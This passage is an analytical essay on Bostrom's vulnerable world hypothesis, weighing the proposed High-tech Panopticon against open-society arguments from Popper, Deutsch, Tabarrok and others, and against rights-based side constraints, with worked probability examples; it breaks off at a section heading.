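| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and nobody intends any harm | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" | Caution before first use |

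Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, but civilization would probably last only a few years if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions after a single release.

Experts do make large mistakes, so the Type-0 example is less fanciful than it sounds. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. The Manhattan Project's scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

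### Changing technology or changing people

In principle, people could protect a vulnerable world in four ways: restricting technological development, changing human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom rejected a complete halt to development and considered differential technological development only a partial answer. Censorship would not do much better, because other scientists would rediscover whatever the censors hid.

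Changing motives is more promising where only a few actors matter. If the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a first-strike advantage would be far less alarming. Changing motives has little promise for Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

An example shows why the reduction is so small. Suppose 8,000 people would use a black ball if they had one. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilization, so suppose the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Reducing the 8,000 people to 4,000 then helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is true in about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 would have been enough.

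Greater altruism would not help much with Type-2b dangers either. Bostrom supposed that most people would do something slightly harmful to save perhaps 1% of their income. Doubling their altruism, so that it took 2% to tempt them, would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1% and 2%.

### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In this scheme, whose names are deliberately Orwellian, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a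 monitoring station watches the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces, and both AI and other people monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world GDP. There are now about 8.3 billion people, and world output is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, so monitoring everybody would cost about $1.16 trillion, still just under 1%. The same method gives about 1.2% for 2019, so his figure was slightly too low unless he valued output by purchasing power, which makes the world economy larger.

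He did not derive the $140 from a budget, and staffing could easily push the cost above it. If the software raised one alert per person per year and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the stations would need about 740,000 full-time officers. With one alert per person per day, they would need 270 million, and at $5,000 a year each, their wages alone would exceed his estimate for the whole system. The system is affordable only if AI makes nearly all the judgments. However, he thought it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

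Policing within some countries would not be enough if an attacker elsewhere could release a pandemic. Bostrom compared a state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy to a failed state that harbours pirates. Some global authority would therefore have to make every state comply. He noted that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower could do this by imposing its will on everyone else. With both kinds of control in place, he thought, research could safely continue even in a vulnerable world. The Panopticon would let people pursue, under surveillance, the kind of knowledge that Joy had wanted them to give up.

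### Building the system in advance

Bostrom doubted that there would be time to build the system if governments compromised by waiting until somebody found a black ball. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments might then have days or even hours to act, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. Agreement between states could take decades. The superpowers faced an obvious danger of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, yet they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and got rid of only some of them.

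He therefore considered building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused. He conceded that this would create "a system for turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on for its own purposes. Possible safeguards include requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate, and showing officials only the information they need. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, since governments have often expanded their powers in emergencies. But a government that already had the system would have more power to abuse in the next emergency.

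In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposed research into a better design, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. He found it encouraging that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, and seldom does anything terrible with it. He also thought there was room for improvement because existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight. But Apple, as he acknowledged, does not have the power of life and death, while the operators of the Panopticon could send armed police.

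### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom concluded that the hypothesis gives people a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He explicitly gave no verdict on the overall balance of reasons. After he presented these ideas at a TED conference, Futurism's *Big Brother* overstated his view, reporting that he thought mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology.

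He named several risks of surveillance. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it against unpopular beliefs, and people who know they are on the record might become "guarded and blandly conventional". He also repeated his earlier warning that a world government could fall into the wrong hands.

Still, the misreading is partly his fault. He wrote that he would say "almost nothing" about the downsides because they were already well known. According to the summary for policymakers at the start of the paper, a general defence against Type-1 inventions would need worldwide real-time surveillance. Readers who stop there will not learn that he left the overall question open.

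### Huemer's case for tyranny

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) called it one of the few arguments against liberty that he found hard to answer. He expected technologies to keep becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and to remain open to misuse. Eventually, he argued, one person will be able to destroy everything at little cost, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to. Once such a technology exists, he wrote, "the next day, the species will be destroyed."

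The title exaggerates, as Huemer admitted. He was defending only an end to privacy, not prison camps or censorship, and he thought that government officials in particular should be watched. He considered two milder remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they might not recognize all of them in time. Engineers could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. When the Soviet Union considered a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles. Huemer left a blank for a better alternative and asked readers to fill it in.

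Some readers suggested moral education. Huemer answered that people already learn not to murder, which makes murder rare, but not rare enough if any one of 8 billion people could kill everybody. Another reader pointed out that states have been by far the most effective instruments of mass killing. Huemer agreed, but said this did not remove the danger posed by individuals.

Huemer was much more confident than Bostrom, with less support. Technology could keep becoming more powerful without ever letting one person kill everyone, just as aircraft became faster for decades without approaching the speed of light. Attack also doesn't always have the advantage. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and the virus could not overcome it by reproducing faster. Huemer's argument is strongest as a warning that nobody has shown where the trend stops.

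### False alarms and missed attacks

Any system that screens for a very rare kind of person will mostly flag the wrong people. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million is 8,000 people among 8 billion. The table shows the results if a screening system flags all 8,000 and a small fraction of everyone else.

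| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per real plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |

A test that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would be remarkably accurate by the standards of predicting violence, but it would still flag 8 million innocent people. Bostrom predicted, without recommending it, that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. He also mentioned a policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a flagged person has only about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter, so a flag alone would not justify detention under that policy.

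A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If the two tests were independent and each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 8,000 innocent people would fail both. In practice, both tests might well flag the same innocent people, such as a chemistry student with odd political opinions.

The Panopticon has an advantage here because it detects preparations instead of predicting who will make them, and most false alarms would lead to a conversation with the wearer rather than years in prison. Bostrom also suggested a partial version, in which only people on a list of those "of heightened concern" would wear tags. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 8 million people would wear them and more than 99.9% of humanity would not. But if the list missed a tenth of the plotters, 800 of them could carry on unobserved.

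How much this matters depends on how much damage each of them could do. Suppose all 8,000 try to destroy a city and the authorities stop 99% of them. Eighty cities are still destroyed, which is horrific but perhaps short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If a single success would kill everyone, stopping 99% would not prevent extinction. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the authorities could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Surveillance therefore has to be closest to perfect against the dangers that matter most to someone following maxipok.

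### Doubts about the hypothesis

Perhaps far fewer than one person in a million would use such a weapon. Most terrorists want something that governments could give them, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and they would not get it by destroying civilization. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they may be bad at organizing it. Appalling attacks have seemed feasible for decades but remain uncommon.

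These are good reasons to lower the estimate, but the danger would not disappear. Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. If only one person in a hundred million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would still be 80 such people. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, having 80 such people instead of 8,000 would cut the risk by about half.

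Nielsen raised a different difficulty. Nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever develop, and confirming it by inventing a sufficiently destructive one would mean destroying civilization. He contrasted it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He thought most people who work on advanced technology assume something like this without arguing for it.

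Nielsen had come to doubt it. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could set the sands alight and perhaps burn the whole surface. He had made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows how a vulnerable world could look friendly to the people in it, though it doesn't show how common such worlds are. He also noted that vulnerability depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines.

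Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objected that the urn metaphor makes invention look almost random. Just as a good mechanic finds the failed part instead of replacing the whole car, Ćirković wanted researchers to map possible technologies well enough to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom had allowed for some of this when he suggested that the balls might have different textures, which give clues to their colour. But he also warned that risk assessment can itself spread hazardous information, and a detailed guide to the technologies that could end civilization would interest the apocalyptic residual.

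Ćirković also argued that surveillance could create the people it is supposed to stop. He named this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death, she despairs of humanity and invites aliens to invade. If heavier policing radicalizes more people, governments will respond with even heavier policing. A fictional example is weak evidence, but the mechanism is believable. On Bostrom's way of counting, doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk only slightly, so the effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a working surveillance system. The effect would matter more if disaffected people worked at the monitoring stations.

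Hobson and Corry (2023) made a more political criticism in *Existential security*. They described the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign yet that an uncritical pursuit of security may lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing". States have traditionally claimed emergency powers against definite threats. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so a government that claims such powers against every risk may never find a reason to give them up. Hobson and Corry also worried that a global security elite would present its own interests as those of humanity.

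Ćirković replied that Hobson and Corry had misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures grow more severe only as the threat does. He is right about what Bostrom wrote, but they have a point about how this would work in practice, because officials would judge the size of the threat, perhaps from evidence they could not safely publish.

### Whether maxipok requires the Panopticon

For the Panopticon to be a counterexample, Maxipok must recommend it, choosing it must be wrong, and the resulting loss must not itself be an existential catastrophe.

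The original hypothesis fails at the first step. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a Type-1 technology will devastate civilization this century, and a 5% chance that such devastation would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. Even a perfect Panopticon would reduce existential risk by only 1.5 percentage points. Maxipok would rule out the Panopticon if it increased the risk of permanent tyranny by more than that. Many people who care only about those now alive would still accept it to avoid a 30% chance of more than a billion deaths. In this example, maxipok supports mass surveillance less than ordinary concern for the living does.

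The stricter hypothesis could change the answer. Suppose the Panopticon would lower existential risk from technology by 80 percentage points if the hypothesis is true and by nothing if it is false, but would raise the risk of permanent tyranny by 20 points either way. Maxipok then favours the Panopticon if the probability that the hypothesis is true exceeds 25%. Bostrom gave no such probability, and someone could agree with him that it is unreasonable to be confident that the world is safe while putting the figure at 20% or 50%.

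But the Panopticon also has to be better than the alternatives. Bostrom suggested starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines. If such measures would achieve 60 of the 80 points of safety while adding only 1 point of tyranny, the full Panopticon would offer 20 more points of safety for 19 more points of tyranny. It would then be the better choice only if the stricter hypothesis were at least 95% likely. Bostrom warned that narrow measures cover only some dangers and may not last, so they might not do this well.

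Even if the Panopticon passes the first step, it may wrong the people who have to wear the tags, and a later section discusses their rights. The objection from lost value is weakest when the danger is greatest. If surveillance raised the probability of an OK outcome from 5% to 80%, it would be worth giving up as much as 94% of the future's value, and expected value would agree with maxipok in nearly every case. If it raised the probability from 90% to 92%, it would be worth giving up only about 2%. In the second case, a gentle and incorruptible Panopticon that made life 10% worse forever, because everyone grew cautious and dull, would be a counterexample to maxipok. The loss would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions, so maxipok would not rule it out.

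The loss also has to last. Bostrom noted that a vulnerability closes when people find an affordable defence, and they could then take off the tags. If no defence is possible, surveillance would have to continue for as long as the dangerous knowledge survived.

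## The reply that open societies are safer, 2018 to 2026

Several writers argue that free societies are better at avoiding catastrophe than closely controlled ones, because people in them notice and correct dangerous mistakes sooner. The case for the High-tech Panopticon assumes the opposite. If these writers are right, giving up freedom would make catastrophe more likely. Maxipok then does not support universal surveillance or an irremovable world government, and nobody has to decide how much liberty to give up for safety.

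### Popper and Deutsch on correcting mistakes

The argument goes back to the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper, who published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945. In Der Spiegel, Popper (1987) divided states into two kinds, those where people can get rid of bad rulers without violence and those where they cannot. In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) argued that philosophers should ask how to set up a state so that people can do this, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato.

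Popper thought the advantage of democracy is that voters can dismiss a government once they have seen what it does. He did not claim that majorities are usually right. He objected even to benevolent dictators, because they take away everyone else's responsibility, so his case against dictatorship did not rest on safety alone.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history. History depends partly on what people will discover, and anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it. This is a problem for a government that plans to keep the world safe for centuries, because it cannot know which inventions will be dangerous or which will save lives. But people can still make narrower predictions about particular inventions.

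The physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's argument to whole civilizations in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He described static societies as engaged in a "relentless struggle to prevent knowledge from growing" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*). Such a society may last a long time by copying its ancestors, but eventually it meets a problem that its traditions cannot solve. One of his examples is Easter Island, according to the Times Higher Education review *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch thought the islanders' real failure was that they could not work out another way to live, rather than that they cut down their trees, as in the familiar account.

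In *Finding Our Way*, a published conversation with Harris, Deutsch said only that people know in principle how civilization and the species can survive. He did not promise that free societies will survive.

The historical evidence for Deutsch's theory is thin. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026) applies it to Iceland, where debate, literacy and trade supposedly helped people survive plague, famine and volcanic eruptions. But it is easy to call a society dynamic after it has survived. Deutsch knew of only one long-lived dynamic society, the modern West, which is a few centuries old and invented nuclear weapons. Before that, humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years with very little technological change.

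How quickly people can solve a problem also matters, because a solution that takes twenty years to find can't stop a danger that kills everyone in five. In *Ingenuity Theory*, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that some modern problems are so complex and fast-moving that societies will too often fail to solve them.

### How freedom could make people safer

People who can criticize a project without fear may find a danger that its supporters have missed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, which biologists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognize these bacteria, and some who had been working towards creating them called for the work to stop. In a closed society, researchers who had promised their rulers success might have kept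 quiet.

Independent governments can also try different policies. Suppose there are ten possible ways to make biological research safe, each with an independent 20% chance of working. A world authority that picks one has a 20% chance of success. If ten countries each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is 89%, and the other countries can copy it. A world authority could run regional experiments too, but its officials would have less reason to admit that a neighbour's policy was better. There would also be no rival states to limit the damage if the authority failed, which was also Caplan's worry.

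Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), add that large and varied groups make better judgments. They cite mathematical work showing that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. But in those models everybody has the same goal and recognizes a better answer once somebody finds it, neither of which is true when people argue about how much risk to accept.

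They also expect voters to refuse risks that might kill them. This is a useful check on a government willing to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects. It is less useful against a 0.1% risk of extinction, because voters may ignore a risk that small and the future people who would lose most cannot vote.

### Tabarrok's reply to Bostrom

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, gave the most direct reply to Bostrom in the 2022 essay "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World". He left out the value of liberty for its own sake because he wanted to show that the Panopticon is a bad idea even for someone who cares only about existential risk.

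Tabarrok supposed that every dangerous technology has an antidote. Vaccines might defeat an engineered germ, and people might survive easy nukes by using stronger building materials or living farther apart. If inventors draw technologies from Bostrom's urn one at a time and in random order, a dangerous one comes before its antidote half the time, and the antidote may then come too late. Tabarrok argued that more inventors working at once would improve the odds, because they might draw both together.

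The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one danger and one antidote. Drawing ten at a time reduces the chance that the danger comes first from 50% to about 45%. Even drawing fifty at a time leaves about a 25% chance.

Tabarrok also argued that faster progress would shorten the wait for an antidote. In the earlier example, a ten-year wait at 2% a year carried a total risk of about 18%. Doubling the speed of all research would cut the wait to five years and the risk to just under 10%. But people have to manufacture an antidote and distribute it, perhaps to the whole world, while a dangerous technology may need only one user. If distribution takes another ten years however fast the research goes, doubling the research speed reduces the risk only from 33% to 26%. If a danger has no antidote, faster research only makes it arrive sooner.

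Tabarrok's argument about the world state is more convincing. Such a state would have to stay in power for centuries to keep preventing dangerous inventions, so it would have reason to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that might enrich its opponents. It would also want dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom had suggested that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away. The Panopticon would also let AI watch almost everything people do and connect it to armed police, which Tabarrok considered a huge risk in itself.

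He added that governments often have the power to solve a problem and don't use it. Almost every country has large farm subsidies because they benefit a small, well-organized group, although economists have long known that they are wasteful. A world government would face the same pressures, with less oversight and a bigger budget to fight over.

None of this shows that dangerous research is safe without supervision. Tabarrok conceded that modest international policing of particular technologies, as with nuclear weapons, could reduce risk. His essay is therefore a better argument for preferring narrow controls to the Panopticon than for having no controls.

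### Fragility and defence

The risk researcher David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argued that civilization could collapse without anyone drawing a black ball. People keep adding useful technologies that depend on one another, and may eventually build a system so fragile that a shock brings it down. In his simplest model, the system fails if any one of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F1, F2 and so on, the probability that the whole system fails is

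1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2)…(1 − Fn).

If a system fails whenever one of its parts fails, and each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, a system with ten parts has an almost 10% chance of failing. With a hundred parts, the chance is 63%.

Real dependencies can be hard to see. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. In an ecosystem, by contrast, several species often do the same job, so the loss of one matters less. Manheim's model gives a reason to avoid a world government on which everything else depends.

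But Manheim did not think free markets would solve the problem. When a company fails, others bear much of the damage, so companies spend too little on preventing such failures. Moderate spending may even make matters worse, because making breakdowns rare gives people time to build something much larger before the next one. He thought preventive policing would not reduce fragility, but that restrictions on technology and effective global governance plausibly could. His argument therefore supports only part of the case for open societies.

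In the 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to make people safer without a central authority. He called it "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies, such as air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and more secure software, that protect them without giving anyone power over them. This is Bostrom's differential technological development with the extra condition that nobody has to be in charge of the defence.

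Suppose each person who catches an engineered germ would infect three others on average. If cleaner indoor air halves transmission and better masks halve it again, each infects only 0.75 others, and the outbreak dies out. These defences work even if nobody identifies the attacker, whereas the Panopticon has to stop almost every attacker in advance.

Such defences do not exist for every danger. Air filters, for example, would not help against easy nukes. In a 2025 sequel, Buterin worried that defensive technology might not be ready if superintelligent AI came within a few years. He suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, which would require a good deal of central control.

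### Evidence from disasters and epidemics

Disaster statistics give some support to the argument for openness. In "The Death Toll from Natural Disasters" (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared annual deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had no fewer disasters than poorer ones, but they had fewer deaths, as did democracies. Kahn calculated that a country of 100 million people would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. He tried to separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth, but democracies differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure.

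*Democratising Risk* cites a study which found that natural disasters killed more people when leaders used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the severity of each disaster. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for this kind of response, in which governments use a crisis to reassert their authority and may make it worse. The study is evidence against the idea that leaders need unrestricted power in emergencies. However, badly run governments may both claim more powers and handle disasters worse, so the powers themselves may not have caused the extra deaths.

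The evidence on famine is clearer. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that a free press and an opposition make it very hard for a government to ignore mass starvation. China had neither between 1958 and 1961, when a famine killed tens of millions of people. Independent India had no famine on that scale. But Drèze and Sen also calculated that India's higher death rate in normal times caused more extra deaths about every eight years than the Chinese famine had. Voters and journalists respond much more to sudden, visible suffering than to familiar deaths, and many existential risks would also be invisible until it was too late.

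The evidence from epidemics is mixed. The Economist, in "Diseases like covid-19 are deadlier in non-democracies" (2020), examined epidemics since 1960 and found lower death rates in democracies than in non-democracies with similar incomes. At the start of the covid-19 outbreak, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease, the kind of suppression that Popper's followers would expect. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that China had almost no excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the United States had about 930,000. India, a democracy, had about 4.7 million, roughly ten times its official count of covid deaths.

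China abruptly dropped its severe restrictions in December 2022. A study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths over the next two months. A government more open to criticism might have prepared better, for example by vaccinating more old people first. Even so, China's toll was about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 280 in the United States in 2020 and 2021. Taiwan and New Zealand, both democracies, also kept deaths very low in those years, so strict control of a disease does not require a dictatorship.

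### Secrecy at Sverdlovsk

An accident in a secret weapons programme is more like the dangers in the vulnerable world hypothesis than an earthquake is. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

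In "The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" (1994), the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then reconstructed what had happened. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They interviewed survivors and relatives to work out where the victims had been, then compared those locations with weather records. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line.

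Because of the cover-up, scientists elsewhere could not learn from the accident for more than a decade. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but a contagious germ could have reached other countries while officials were still blaming tainted meat. Open debate abroad did not make up for the missing facts, and in the 1980s Meselson himself found the Soviet explanation plausible.

But democracies can keep this kind of secrecy too. *Democratising Risk* describes how the United States responded to the nuclear threat with unprecedented military secrecy and gave the president alone the power to launch an attack. Even free countries may do their most dangerous work out of public view, so comparing democracies with dictatorships can overlook important secrecy within democracies.

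All this evidence comes from disasters that most people survived, in a world that has never had a single government. It makes it plausible that suppressing bad news is dangerous, but it doesn't show how often an open or closed society would prevent a mistake that kills everyone, because a country could handle earthquakes very well and still permit an experiment that ends humanity.

Humanity's long record of safe inventions is not much more reassuring. On Tabarrok's highest estimate, people have made about a billion inventions. If every 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007% risk of catastrophe, civilization would have had about an even chance of surviving until now. But he thought people might be making three billion inventions a year within two centuries. At the same risk per invention, civilization would have only a 12% chance of surviving a year.

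### Mistakes that nobody survives

Popper thought voters could judge a party because they had felt the effects of its time in power. But after an extinction, no voters would be left to judge. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord pointed out that humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, so it has to get through its entire future without one.

Popper's followers can reply that people can discover that an idea is bad by criticizing it before they carry it out, as the biologists did with mirror bacteria. The physicists of the Manhattan Project did the same, though in secret, when they checked whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In such cases, it matters most that someone who understands the plan is free to object and that the people in charge listen.

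They also have to listen in time. Samuel Kuypers proposes that political systems should make it as easy as possible to replace bad decision-makers, not merely possible without violence. Delay is one obstacle, since an election in three years cannot correct a policy that will destroy the world next month.

Freedom also gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this problem "the unilateralist's curse". It arises when several well-meaning people can each take some step on their own. Even if most of them correctly judge it too dangerous, the most optimistic may go ahead.

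An example with invented numbers shows how the curse competes with the benefits of criticism. Suppose an experiment would kill everyone, but nobody knows this yet. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of discovering the danger and a 1% chance of wrongly deciding the experiment is safe enough to run. These chances are all independent.

| Laboratories | Someone discovers the danger | Catastrophe if a warning always comes in time | Catastrophe if warnings come too late |
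|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.01% | 63% |

If warnings come in time and everybody obeys them, a hundred laboratories are much safer than one, but ten are more dangerous than one, because the extra chances to make the mistake outweigh the extra chances to discover the danger. If warnings come too late, each new laboratory adds to the risk.

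Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by acting only if a majority agrees. With ten laboratories and independent errors, the chance that six or more would wrongly approve the experiment is less than one in a billion. Scientists' errors are seldom independent, because they read the same papers and share the same assumptions, but a vote would still help. It would require no surveillance of ordinary people, though it would not stop anyone who ignored the result or who wanted to kill everybody.

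A single authority would remove the curse but could still make mistakes. If it considered a hundred different deadly experiments and had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, the total risk would again be 63%.

Openness therefore helps most when harm builds up slowly or stays local, when experts can recognize a danger before anyone acts, or when people can protect themselves without finding the attacker. When one person can use published knowledge to do irreversible harm, openness helps least, and open discussion may even make that harm easier to do.

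Under maxipok, the argument makes the Panopticon less attractive but does not rule it out. In the earlier example, the Panopticon was worthwhile if the stricter hypothesis was more than 25% likely. If suppressed warnings and mistakes by the central authority add another 10 percentage points of existential risk, that threshold rises to 37.5%. A philosopher can still imagine a controlled world whose rulers welcome criticism and seldom make mistakes.

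Popper himself thought that complete openness, like complete freedom, would be self-defeating. Someone who accepts his view can support licensing dangerous research and inspecting laboratories, provided that voters can dismiss the regulators. Voters would find it much harder to dismiss the people who ran the Panopticon, because those people could watch the opposition organize.

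## Rights as limits on how extinction may be prevented, 2019 to 2026

Critics of the High-tech Panopticon can argue that forcing eight billion people to wear cameras would wrong them, even if it prevented an existential catastrophe. This objection leads to a restricted version of maxipok: maximize the probability of an OK outcome, but only by means that respect people's rights.

Bostrom's disclaimer about other moral ends allows this. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a post defending him and others, says he is not a consequentialist.

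How much the restriction lowers the chance of an OK outcome depends on the best permissible alternative. Suppose that chance is 80% if governments do nothing, 88% if they license laboratories and 90% if they monitor everyone. Someone who thinks that monitoring everyone violates rights will choose licensing and give up two percentage points. If licensing had no effect, they would give up ten percentage points.

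### Side constraints and thresholds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard account of side constraints, which are rights treated as limits on what anyone may do, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted this view with treating violations of rights as bad outcomes and minimizing the total. A government that minimized violations might punish a man it knew to be innocent, to stop an angry mob from killing several other people. If rights are side constraints, the government may not punish him, even though the mob will violate more rights than the punishment would have.

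Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. When a government sacrifices one person for others, the others benefit at that person's expense, and there is no larger social being that both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain.

An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences, while a threshold constraint gives way once obeying it would do enough harm. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question at issue here, whether people may break side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Danks (2014), in *A Modern Pascal's Wager for Mass Electronic Surveillance*, observes that most people think a constraint can give way if the consequences are severe enough. For example, it may be permissible to kill one person to save a billion. He adds that this need not make the killing right, because some dilemmas have no right answer.

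### How the future swamps a threshold

Suppose that a constraint gives way when breaking it would save a million lives, and that a small chance of saving many lives counts the same as saving the expected number for certain. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives. If these count in full, the constraint gives way to any reduction r in the probability of extinction for which

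r × 10¹⁶ ≥ 10⁶.

A reduction of one in ten billion is enough. Nobody could measure such a small change, but a determined advocate could claim it for almost any policy.

A higher threshold does not help much. A constraint that could be overridden only to save as many people as are now alive, about 8.3 billion, could still be overridden to reduce extinction risk by less than one in a million. To rule out overriding it for a reduction of one percentage point, the threshold would have to exceed 10¹⁴ lives, about 12,000 times the present population, which would make the constraint absolute for every purpose except preventing extinction.

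Real decisions can involve probabilities this small. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller sums help in proportion, $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. A constraint against murder with a threshold of a million lives would then permit someone to kill a stranger for $10,000 if the killer gave the money to AI safety researchers.

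But the same arithmetic can also count against the murder. If the murder discredited the research and so raised the risk by one in ten billion, the expected loss would be a million lives. Danks makes a similar point about surveillance. The fear of a terrible attack does not justify all surveillance that might prevent it, because surveillance might also provoke attacks or overwhelm analysts with false leads. The mathematician Blaise Pascal's case for piety has the same flaw. He argued that any chance of God's existence justifies living piously, because the reward is infinite. That argument fails if there is also some chance of a God who rewards only doubters.

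The calculation gives rights no weight. Whether it favours violating them depends entirely on whether doing so would slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction, and nobody can measure so small a change.

### The argument from high stakes

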